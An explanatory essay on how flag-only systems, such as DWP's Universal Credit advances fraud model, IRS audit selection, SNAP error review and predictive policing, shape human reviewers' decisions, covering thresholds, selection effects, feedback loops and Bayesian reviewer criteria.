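# How systems that only flag cases influence the people who review them

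## What a flag-only system does and where it could change outcomes

A flag-only system marks some cases with a flag, or alert, and leaves a human reviewer to check and decide them. Banks use such systems to pick out suspicious payments, tax offices to choose returns for audit, hospitals to mark spots on scans, and AI developers to monitor what their AI systems do.

A flag can delay a payment even when the person who reviews the case decides in the claimant's favour. In Britain, someone who has just claimed Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills until the first payment. A machine learning model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent, and a high estimate sends it to an employee, who approves or declines it before any money moves. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances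 Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, requests that the model flagged and an employee then approved had a median delay of one day, compared with zero for requests that no fraud check picked out. The department regards the effect as minimal.

*Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes alarm systems as gathering and analysing information, while the human chooses and carries out the response. By this division, software that puts a file in an official's queue is flag-only, but software that drafts a refusal for the official to sign is already helping to choose the response. The benefit model fits this definition a little awkwardly. Although a person decides every request it flags, requests that no fraud control picks out go through automatically without review.

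### Flags before, during and after a decision

The benefit flag arrives before anyone has judged the request, but in other settings a flag appears while the reviewer is already looking at the case. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied airport security screeners, whose software can mark a suspicious area on the X-ray image of a bag. Because it marks only part of a case, the software can make an error that a flag on a whole file cannot. Researchers call this error a miscue, which means that the flag points to the wrong place while a real problem lies elsewhere in the same case. For example, the software may mark a harmless bottle when there is a knife in another corner of the bag.

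A system can also flag a case after a person has decided it. A recital of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) gives the example of software that compares a teacher's finished grades with the teacher's usual pattern and flags inconsistencies. The Act can exempt such a system from its high-risk category if the system is not meant to replace or influence the earlier assessment "without proper human review" (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

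Timing affects what a flag can do. Before a decision, it can determine whether anybody looks at all. During one, it can draw the eye to one place and away from another. After one, it can only reopen the matter, and the original grade survives as a record of what the teacher decided unaided. (A teacher who knows that the check is coming may of course grade closer to the usual pattern in the first place.)

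### Thresholds and error rates

Most of these systems first compute a score. Counsel's *Good decision making* describes the benefit model as giving each claimant a risk score and flagging those above a threshold for staff to review. Somebody chooses that threshold, and the consequences of the choice are easiest to see with numbers.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are bad, such as fraudulent claims. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem, is 1%. If the system flags 80 of the 100 bad cases, its hit rate is 80%. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound cases, its false alarm rate is 5%.

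| | Bad cases | Sound cases | All cases | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 | 13.9% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 | 0.21% |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

The 13.9% is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that point to a real problem. In general:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

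People easily confuse this figure with the false alarm rate. A vendor can truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 5% for a system whose flags are wrong six times in seven, because the 5% is a share of sound cases, which are so numerous. If the base rate were 10% and the system's two error rates stayed the same, its flags would be right 64% of the time.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter setting might cut the hit rate to 56% and the false alarm rate to 1%. Reviewers would then get 155 flags, 36% of them correct, and the number of bad cases left unflagged would rise from 20 to 44. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold in a cockpit simulation where an alert warned student pilots of aircraft on a collision course. This reduced missed conflicts from 10 to 4 out of 46, but raised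 false alarms from 10 to 16 out of 34 harmless aircraft. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually prefer a lower threshold because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. When real hazards are rare, that preference produces many false alarms.

### Four routes from a flag to an outcome

The arithmetic so far does not include the reviewer. Flags could change people's final outcomes in four ways, and a system may work almost entirely through one of them.

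A flag-only system could change outcomes most directly by selecting which cases are reviewed. An office with the staff to review 575 files would have five or six bad cases among them on average if it chose the files at random, but 80 if it reviewed the 575 flagged files. This difference arises even if reviewers ignore the flag once they open a file. DWP's reviewers come close to working this way, since they see no risk rating and do not learn that the model generated the referral.

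When reviewers see the flag, it may also affect how they judge the case. A reviewer can take an odd gap in a bank statement for carelessness in an unflagged file but for forgery in a flagged one.

Flagging can also change how people judge the unflagged cases they still review. A radiologist who reads every scan may search a little less thoroughly when the software has marked nothing. In the worked example, this could make the reviewer more likely to overlook the 20 bad cases that the system missed, which only the reviewer can still catch.

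A flag-only system could also change what the organisation records and learns. DWP counts a flagged request as a correct referral if an employee declines it, and *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official transparency record for the system, lists past outcomes of advances as the model's training target. Suppose that the reviewers in the example refuse all 80 bad cases they see, and also 100 sound ones that looked doubtful partly because of the flag. The organisation will log 180 of the 575 flags as correct, or 31%, when the true figure is 13.9%. It will log the 20 bad cases that nobody opened as sound. A model trained on these records learns to treat the wrongly refused requests as fraud, and each wrongful refusal that it prompts raises its measured accuracy. DWP partly guards against missing unflagged bad cases by also sending staff a random sample of low-risk requests.

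### Compliance and reliance

Research on alarms distinguishes two ways a flag-only system can change outcomes through the reviewer's judgement. Compliance is the tendency to act as a flag suggests when one appears, and reliance is the tendency to take no precautions when no flag appears. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had students sort items in a simulated production task using a warning indicator, and varied how informative the indicator was. The students only partly adjusted to its quality, and they kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. Meyer took the results to suggest that trust in a warning system has these two dimensions, and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) based a general analysis on them.

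False alarms give people a reason to doubt the flags they see, so they should lower compliance, while misses give people a reason to keep looking when there is no flag, so they should lower reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects are really separate. Students did a tracking task with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures, which a synthetic voice announced for some of them. For one group, the voice announced all 40 failures but also gave false alarms on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. These students knew which kind of error to expect and had no reason to watch the gauge while the voice was silent. Yet even on silent trials they tracked worse than students whose aid was perfect, which suggests that the gauge was taking their attention. False alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.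 So although the two behaviours are distinct, a designer who changes one should expect the other to change too.

For a reviewer, "acting as the flag suggests" is also ambiguous, since it could mean opening the file or concluding that the claimant is a fraud. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang distinguish blind compliance from verified compliance. In their example, a person who complies blindly with a smoke detector leaves the building at once, while a person who verifies the alarm looks for smoke before deciding. Systems that leave decisions to people depend on the reviewer verifying the flag before deciding.

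### What counts as influence

A flag influences a decision if the reviewer would have decided the case differently without it. Agreement between the flag and the decision is weak evidence of influence. An auditor who rejects a flagged expense claim because the receipt is an obvious forgery would probably have rejected it anyway, and in that case the flag only brought the claim to the auditor's attention. If nobody would have opened the file without the flag, the comparison is with the default outcome, which for a benefit advance is payment.

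A reviewer decides each case either with a flag or without one, so researchers can't observe a flag's influence in a single case. They have to infer it by comparing similar cases that reviewers judged with and without flags.

Influence in this sense can be good or bad. Suppose that reviewers reading the 575 files without flags would refuse 30 requests, all of them fraudulent, and that with flags they refuse 80. The extra 50 refusals may be the 50 frauds they would otherwise have let through, which is what the office bought the system to catch, or they may be requests from honest claimants. The amount of influence is the same either way, and distinguishing the two outcomes requires knowing which requests were fraudulent. A finding that flags change decisions is therefore not in itself a criticism of them, since a flag that never changed a decision would be useless.

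In medicine, some flags have had a welcome influence on doctors. *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) used data from a large reminder system for preventing further heart disease in patients who already had it. Doctors acted on the reminders they received, probably because they found them informative, and there was no evidence that they relied on the absence of a reminder. The paper presents this as support for the view that reminders can bring treatment closer to the guidelines.

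### Three starting views

DWP's safeguards help prevent a wrong flag from turning into a wrong refusal, but they do much less about the choice of whom to check. Flags are commonly seen as harmless because a person decides, and DWP calls this human decision "the ultimate safeguard". The employee reviews all the available information, a claimant who is declined can ask again, and payment decisions can be appealed.

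The model's critics attack that choice. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) found that the model, in service since 2021, was still in use and still controversial. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* argues that the model is biased in the risk scores it gives to different groups. That objection would stand even if the employee who reviewed the cases were perfectly fair. A stronger version of the objection is that flags also steer the employee's judgement. Meyer's finding that students could not ignore worthless warnings gives this some support, although a student doing a short laboratory task is in a very different position from a trained official with a full file.

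Others expect the opposite, that reviewers will mostly ignore flags. Wickens and Colcombe describe the "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to respond late or disregard the alerts. Onnasch and colleagues note that in extreme cases operators stop responding altogether. When 495 of every 575 flags are false, a reviewer could soon become sceptical.

People may also differ in how they respond to flags. Schuler and Yang gave 41 students an aid whose alarms were right 70% of the time. By the last quarter of the session, the students followed an average of 54% of alarms without checking, but most were far from that average. Some 15 or 16 students followed more than 90% of alarms without checking, and about as many followed fewer than 10% without checking. The second group could include both students who checked carefully and students who had given up on the aid.

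The three views predict different results for the 10,000 cases. If the person decides independently, refusals among the 575 flagged files will be the same whether or not reviewers can see the flags. If flags steer judgement, visible flags will change those refusals. Reviewers who also look at the other 9,425 files may then miss bad cases they would have caught without the system. If reviewers ignore the flags, seeing them won't change how many of the 80 flagged bad cases they catch.

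## How choosing which cases get reviewed changes outcomes

Reviewers can refuse only the cases they receive. If an office approves all other cases automatically, the choice of which cases to review determines who can be refused, even if every reviewer is careful and unbiased.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each send in 10,000 requests for a benefit advance, and 100 requests in each group are fraudulent. The system flags 400 requests from group A and 800 from group B. In each group, one in ten flagged requests is fraudulent. The same reviewers read all the flagged requests without knowing which group each came from. They refuse 90% of the fraudulent requests they read and 5% of the honest ones.

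| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests | 400 | 800 |
| Fraudulent requests among them | 40 | 80 |
| Fraudulent requests refused | 36 | 72 |
| Honest requests refused | 18 | 36 |
| Honest requests held up, then approved | 342 | 684 |
| Fraudulent requests paid | 64 | 28 |

Group B ends up with 108 refusals and group A with 54, although the groups are equally honest and the reviewers treat them identically. An honest person in group B is twice as likely to be refused an advance, and a fraudster in group A is more than twice as likely to get one. An auditor who checked only the reviewers' work would see no difference between the groups, because the reviewers refuse 13.5% of the flagged files from each.

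### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP's advances model selects which claims get reviewed. In the financial year 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. It once interviewed every claimant to check their circumstances before paying. Trendall reports that after applications moved online, the department received a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims in about eighteen months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The model was part of the response. Whether it looks like a relief or a burden depends partly on the alternative, since it spares many claimants a check compared with interviewing everyone, but singles some people out compared with paying everyone immediately.

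DWP measures the model against a control group, which combines its random sample of low-risk requests with a random sample of high-risk ones to stand for advances in general. Reviewers refuse flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in the combined sample. (DWP writes that it combines the two samples "in equal proportions". If that meant half and half, without weighting, the ratio could never exceed 2. The department presumably draws the same fraction of each kind.)

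A ratio of 2.9 limits how much fraud the model can send to staff. If refusals measured fraud correctly and the model flagged 5% of requests, the flagged requests would contain 14.5% of the fraud, and the model would miss the other 85.5%. The department withholds the real number of flags, but Trendall reports its disclosure that staff rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. The department credits its other controls with preventing much more.

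The 2025 assessment also compares groups of claimants. The first two columns of figures below are DWP's. Multiplying them gives the third, the likelihood that a request from each group was flagged and then refused. The comparison group is claimants aged 35 to 44 for age, and UK nationals for nationality.

| Group | Relative likelihood of a flag | Relative likelihood that staff refuse a flagged request | Relative likelihood of a flag and a refusal |
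|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group is based on 0.1% of the data, and few people of that age can claim Universal Credit. The row for ages 55 to 65 is more informative. Staff found much less wrong with flagged requests from this group than with those from the comparison group, but people aged 55 to 65 were 1.6 times as likely to be refused because the model flagged so many of them. They were also more than 2.8 times as likely to have an advance delayed and then approved. The department conceded that for some age groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it.

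The figures for non-UK nationals look like those of groups A and B. The model flagged their requests more than twice as often as those of UK nationals, and staff refused about the same share of flagged requests from each. This could happen if fraud were more common in requests from non-UK nationals, or if it were equally common and the model flagged their requests more readily. The refusal rate among flagged requests doesn't show which explanation is right, but the rate among unflagged requests could, if the department broke down its random sample of low-risk requests by nationality. DWP also notes that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so the model may flag a group more often because fraudsters imitate its honest members.

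Leaving nationality and similar factors out of the model does not prevent such a gap, because other details of a claim may differ between nationalities. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which watches over the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit, examined the model following complaints of discrimination. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepted the department's assurance that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model, and it took no further action. The department could not measure a gap for ethnicity or sex because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

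### Refusals as the measure of fraud

All these figures are calculated as if every refusal proved the flag right. The control group corrects for part of this circularity, because the same staff judge flagged and randomly selected requests without knowing which is which. If staff tended to refuse too many requests, this would affect both samples and make the model look worse than it is. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 13.9% of flagged cases were bad, against 1% of all cases. If reviewers refused every bad case and 5% of the sound ones, they would refuse 18.2% of the flagged cases and 5.95% of a random sample. The measured ratio would be about 3, while the true ratio is 13.9.

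The control group helps much less if the model tends to flag the same honest people whom reviewers tend to refuse. Suppose that a model flags requests with documents that are hard to verify, and that 1% of the flagged requests are fraudulent, the same share as among all requests. Reviewers catch every fraud, but they also refuse 14% of the honest people with such documents, compared with 4% of honest people in general. They would then refuse 14.9% of flagged requests and 5% of a random sample, a ratio of 3, even though the model is no better than chance at detecting fraud.

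Nothing published suggests that DWP's model is this bad, but the ratio alone can't rule it out. That would take a fuller investigation than the review itself to establish which requests were fraudulent. The department does not do this systematically. Its permanent secretary told MPs that it has no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). It infers the level of fraud from wider statistics instead.

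### What hiding the score leaves unchanged

DWP hides the model's score and role from reviewers, so they can hardly defer to the model. A reviewer may still guess that they received a file because something looked wrong with it. Reviewers also receive random low-risk cases, and the more of these there are, the less reliable that guess is.

The campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating a DWP algorithm that seemed to target disabled people, and found similar safeguards. In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, Foxglove concludes that "the algorithm does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review" and that the score does not appear to control investigations or the status of a claim. Foxglove does not name the system. It may not be the advances model, because Foxglove says a caseworker reviews every case, whereas advance requests go through without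 review unless a fraud control selects them.

That difference matters a great deal. If caseworkers review every case whatever its score, the score can hardly affect who gets refused, and Foxglove's conclusion follows. If they review only some cases, hiding the score protects the judgement of each file but not the choice of files. Groups A and B had perfectly blind reviewers, and group B still had twice the refusals. (For what it is worth, the published figures for the advances model run against the suspicion that started Foxglove's inquiry. Claimants who reported an illness were only 0.37 times as likely as others to get a flag, although the department warns that a reported illness is not the same thing as a disability.)

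A review can also burden people who pass it. The department expects its Targeted Case Review scheme to review the claims of more than two million Universal Credit recipients by the end of the decade. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain". According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department was testing an AI model in November 2026 to pick claims for review, and it again promised that staff will make all the decisions.

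### Tax audits in the United States

In some American tax audits, a flag can cost people money before anyone has judged their case. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducts about 70% of its audits by post, writing to the taxpayer to ask for proof of some item, such as the right to claim a child. If no answer comes by the deadline, the agency generally disallows the item. A claim that would have been accepted by default therefore fails once it is flagged, unless the taxpayer sends the right papers in time.

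Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined whom the IRS selects for audit, using about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates with one method that tends to understate it and another that tends to overstate it, and checked that the methods behave this way using North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

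Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for working people on low and middle incomes. An automated program selects most of the audits in this group. It flags returns using rules and risk scores, and no examiner looks at a return before it goes to audit. The program does not use race and would treat identical returns the same way, so an examiner's prejudice can't explain the gap.

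Different rates of cheating might explain it, but ordinary audits can't test this, because they reveal errors only on the returns that the agency chose to audit. Elzayn and colleagues got around the problem with nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers whom the agency had picked at random for research. For each race and each level of underreported tax, they calculated:

chance of an audit = (share of audited people with that level of underreporting × audit rate) ÷ share of all people with that level of underreporting

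The ordinary audits and the estimates of race supply the two terms in the numerator. The denominator requires random audits because it includes people the program would not have selected for audit. Black claimants underreported somewhat more on average, but the IRS audited them more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the gap to what the agency chooses to look for. Its main program for these claimants is designed to find wrongly claimed credits. In simulations based on the random audits, a program with that aim selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others, while one designed to find the largest total of unpaid tax from any cause selected them at a lower rate. The claimants who owe the most tend to be those who hide business income, and they are disproportionately not Black. The second program would detect more unpaid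 tax, but each audit would cost more, because examining a business is much more expensive than asking by post for proof about a child.

The random audits show a similar mismatch by income. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found that in 2014 the lowest earners faced a higher audit rate than everyone except people earning nearly $1 million. Yet the highest earners misreported most often and had the largest average corrections.

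The IRS acknowledged the racial disparity in May 2023. It then began to audit fewer claimants of the credit and to test two new selection models, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). As of that report, the IRS had no results from these changes.

### Staff time and the order of the queue

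In the examples so far, somebody acts on every flag. Staff often get more flags than they can read, so the outcome of a flagged case also depends on its place in the queue.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates how the choice of cases to review changes outcomes in SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states that get 6% or more of their SNAP spending wrong will have to pay part of the cost of the benefit. A state can reduce its errors by having experienced staff recheck cases before payment. The simulation compares two ways of directing these reviewers. A risk score ranks cases by the probability of an error, and the reviewer must then search the file for it. An AI flag marks a specific discrepancy, such as a wage in the system that doesn't match the payslip.

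The simulation uses real errors that state auditors found in random samples of cases, but Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are right. A reviewer needs five minutes to check a flag, or ten minutes to search one part of a file, such as earned income. In an hour, a reviewer can check twelve flags or search three parts of each of two files. When the review hours run out, the remaining payments go out without review, including any that the AI flagged.

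In the basic version with AI flags alone, reviewers work through the kinds of error in order of how much each has cost the state in the past, starting with the highest. They reach a kind of error with a small past total later, even if the error in a particular case is large. Chohlas-Wood also tried other orders, including a random one. With enough staff time, flags alone brought 19 of the 27 states and districts that were above the 6% limit below it in every order, because reviewers eventually read the same flags. The order changed only the cost of getting there. It affects people's payments when the office stops before the end of the queue, which offices that need a queue usually do.

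Combining the two tools worked better. Reviewers first checked all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched the cases without flags. This brought 26 of the 27 below the limit. Where both methods succeeded, the combination cost about a seventh as much at the median as using risk scores alone. The advantage shrank but did not disappear when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions. Even a risk score that identified exactly which cases contained an error cost three times as much, since reviewers still had to find the error.

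The exception was the District of Columbia, which shows another way a flag can affect a review. Under the combined procedure, a reviewer who has checked the flags in a case does not search the rest of it. A flag on the rent can therefore leave a mistake about wages undiscovered, while the same mistake in a file without flags might be found in the later search. The district needed to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars and reached 55%. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases as well, the district got below the limit, but most other places had to spend more. The procedure alone causes reviewers to miss these mistakes, and would do so even if flags had no influence on their attention.

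The AI never flags some errors. If an applicant has not mentioned a job, the file contains nothing for the AI to compare. In the simulation, flags alone quickly brought California below the limit, but Massachusetts was still above the limit when reviewers ran out of detectable errors.

### How past reviews affect later selection

When developers train a system on the results of earlier reviews, the choice of cases in one year affects the choice in the next. Staff find no problems in unflagged cases because they don't review them, and the next version learns to flag cases like those in which staff found problems before. Each year's new records therefore come mainly from the kinds of cases that earlier records led staff to review.

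Reviewers supply labels, meaning known outcomes such as "fraudulent" or "sound", only for the cases they select. Researchers call the resulting gap in the records the selective labels problem. Treating the missing labels as "sound" makes the problem worse, because the system is then trained to treat cases like the ones it missed as safe.

Labels can also be wrong in the cases that staff do select. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* describes a warning about this from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS division responsible for these taxpayers uses past audit results to plan new audits. A taxpayer who does not reply usually loses the claim, so the division could select the types of return whose filers tend not to answer letters rather than those that break the rules.

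The best-known demonstration of such a loop comes from policing, where the software flags places rather than files. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated using PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, to find drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its predictions with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. Once the program learned from the crimes that police discovered, it repeatedly sent them back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the true pattern, according to the summary by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). The estimate of drug use is open to dispute, but the loop does not depend on it. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group points out in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the data would become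 unrepresentative even if they were representative at the start.

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball for one in area B. Every day a police officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

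Suppose the areas have equal crime, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because of an accident of past policing. On average, area A gets 60 of the next 100 patrols. If one patrol in ten finds a crime, these add six red balls and four black ones. The urn is still 60% red, so the new records seem to confirm the old ones. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about urns to show that the long-run split is random, with odds that depend only on the starting balls. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour may end up with any split, and more patrols will not correct it.

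The outcome is more extreme if the areas differ. In this example, a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 20% of the time in area B, so B should get two-thirds of the patrols. The urn starts with 100 balls of each colour. Each round consists of 1,000 patrols, which for simplicity are split exactly according to the current share of each colour.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | New crimes recorded in A | New crimes recorded in B | B's share of all records afterwards |
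|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 57.1% |
| 2 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 114 | 62.0% |
| 3 | 380 | 620 | 38 | 124 | 65.5% |
| 4 | 345 | 655 | 35 | 131 | 68.2% |
| 5 | 318 | 682 | 32 | 136 | 70.4% |

In the fourth round, area B's share passes the correct figure and keeps rising. It rises both because each patrol in B finds more crime and because B gets more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the area with more crime gets all the patrols, however small the difference. Even with crime rates of 10% and 11%, their urn model is certain to end up sending every patrol to the second area.

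However, the long-run result can take a very long time to appear. With those two rates and an even start in a large urn, the second area would have only about 56% of the balls by the time the first area's record had grown tenfold, and about two-thirds after it had grown a thousandfold. An agency might replace its software several times before then. We can therefore learn more from the proof about the direction of the error than about its size in any given year. Programs that give old data less weight can drift faster, because recent patrols then make up more of the record. In simulations that used Oakland's figures and gradually reduced the weight of old data, the urn model was sending every patrol to the busier of two areas within 1,000 days, when the correct share was 56.7%.

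### What breaks the loop

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discounting records from the places that get the most attention. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, the agency drops 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% in the second. If the agency in the example above uses this rule from the start, B has 54.5% of the patrols in the second round. Patrols then find about 45 crimes in A and 109 in B, and the agency keeps about 25 and 50 of them. The new records match the true one-to-two ratio of crime, however the patrols are divided. A less wasteful method keeps every record but weights it in inverse proportion to the chance of a visit. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's data in this way, its predictions moved around the correct split, though with considerable noise.

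Information that does not depend on the patrols, such as residents' reports of crime, also helps. If the reports are accurate and count as much as crimes that officers discover, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is above the correct 56.7% but far from 100%. A benefits office gets less of this information because successful fraud seldom has a victim who notices it.

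An office that uses a strict threshold has to review some unflagged cases at random, in addition to discounting. Every area in the urn model has some chance of a visit, but a case below the threshold has none, so it produces no records to weight. If the office reviews one in a hundred unflagged cases, it can count each problem it finds there as a hundred in the training data. It can also use these reviews to estimate how many problems the system misses. SNAP already has such a sample because federal rules require states to check random cases in depth. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk scores on those checks rather than on cases that an earlier model had selected.

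DWP's random sample of low-risk requests could serve the same purpose for the advances model. But DWP withholds the description of the model's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the data includes the sample or how heavily the sample is weighted.

Random selection corrects bias in which cases get reviewed, but not bias in the reviews themselves. Ensign and colleagues assume that an officer who visits an area finds crime there at the true rate, and they warn that their remedy may fail otherwise. It may also fail in an office whose reviewers wrongly refuse one kind of honest claimant more often than others, because a random sample would still record those refusals as fraud and the next model would learn from them.

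## How far a flag should move a rational reviewer

A reviewer has to decide how much weight to give a flag. If the system is any good, ignoring its flags would be a mistake, and so would refusing everyone it flags. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weight is right. Real reviewers are hard to judge without this benchmark, because someone who decides differently when a flag appears may be reasoning well.

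### The odds with and without a flag

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. In the example of 10,000 cases, the odds that a case is bad start at 1 to 99. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a flag is 16 times as likely for a bad case as for a sound one (0.80 ÷ 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 16:

odds after a flag = (1 ÷ 99) × 16 = 16 ÷ 99, which is the same 13.9% as before

The absence of a flag is also evidence. It occurs in 20% of bad cases and 95% of sound ones, so it multiplies the odds that a case is bad by about 0.21 (0.20 ÷ 0.95). This gives the earlier figure of 0.21% for unflagged cases.

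A reviewer who refuses a request only when fraud is more likely than not can't refuse on a flag alone, because a flagged case has only a 13.9% chance of being fraudulent. The rest of the evidence has to come from the file. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is in a fraudulent case as in a sound one. To reach even odds, the reviewer needs evidence with a ratio of 99 if there is no system, about 6.2 if the system has flagged the case, and about 470 if it has not, which is about 76 times the ratio needed for a flagged case.

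If 60% of fraudulent files and 4% of honest ones have an odd gap in a bank statement, the gap has a likelihood ratio of 15. It raises the probability of fraud to 71% in a flagged file but to only 3% in an unflagged one. A reviewer who attributes the gap to forgery in the flagged file and to carelessness in the unflagged one may therefore be reasoning consistently.

According to Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, compliance should depend only on the share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value), and reliance only on the share of unflagged cases that are sound. In this example, those shares are 13.9% and 99.8%. However, the students they tested also relied less on a system whose flags were often wrong.

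### The reviewer's best criterion

A reviewer usually has only a noisy impression of each case, rather than clear-cut evidence such as a gap that is either there or not. Signal detection theory covers this situation. Some honest files look worse than some fraudulent ones, so the reviewer will make mistakes wherever they draw the line, which the theory calls the criterion. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to a person and an alarm working together, treating them as two imperfect detectors with partly overlapping information.

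Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the best criterion for each situation. In slightly simpler notation:

criterion without a system = U × (1 − p) ÷ p

criterion after a flag = U × [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (F ÷ H)

criterion when there is no flag = U × [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [(1 − F) ÷ (1 − H)]

The criterion is the likelihood ratio that the reviewer's own evidence must reach before they act. The base rate is p, the system's hit rate is H, and its false alarm rate is F. U is the loss from acting on a sound case divided by the loss from letting a bad one pass, each measured against the correct decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) states the rule in words: the reviewer should use one criterion for flagged cases and another for unflagged cases, replacing the base rate in each with the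 probability of a problem given that result.

If both errors are equally bad, U is 1 and the formulas give the earlier figures of 99, 6.2 and 470. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a missed fraud, all three figures triple, but the flagged and unflagged criteria still differ by a factor of 76. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the best size of this shift depends only on the system's error rates, so it is the same for novices and experts and for strict and lenient offices. In most of the experiments they review, people shifted less than this.

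The effect on outcomes can be large. The table shows how many requests a reviewer would refuse on average if they read all 10,000 files and used the best criteria. It assumes that the reviewer's impressions of fraudulent and honest files follow normal distributions, that their impression of fraudulent files is on average two standard deviations worse, and that both kinds of error are equally bad.

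| | Requests | Refused without a system | Refused with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, flagged | 80 | 7.8 | 42.8 |
| Fraudulent, not flagged | 20 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Honest, flagged | 495 | 0.2 | 13.9 |
| Honest, not flagged | 9,405 | 4.6 | 0.2 |

With flags, the reviewer makes about 71 mistakes instead of 95. But for the 495 honest people whom the system wrongly flags, the chance of a refusal rises from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 36, even though the reviewer has made no error of reasoning. The reviewer also catches fewer of the 20 frauds that the system misses. So when a reviewer catches fewer unflagged problems, that does not prove the reviewer has become careless, since some of the drop is the correct response to an informative system.

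The best threshold for the system also depends on the reviewer. Sorkin and Woods observed that designers usually choose the threshold that gives an alarm the best error rates on its own, and showed that this is not the best setting for the alarm and the person together. The settings below illustrate this with the same imaginary reviewer. The first is new, and the other two come from the earlier discussion of thresholds.

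| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Mistakes if the office refuses every flagged request automatically | Mistakes if the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.1% | 83 | 75 |
| 56% | 1% | 143 | 66 |
| 80% | 5% | 515 | 71 |

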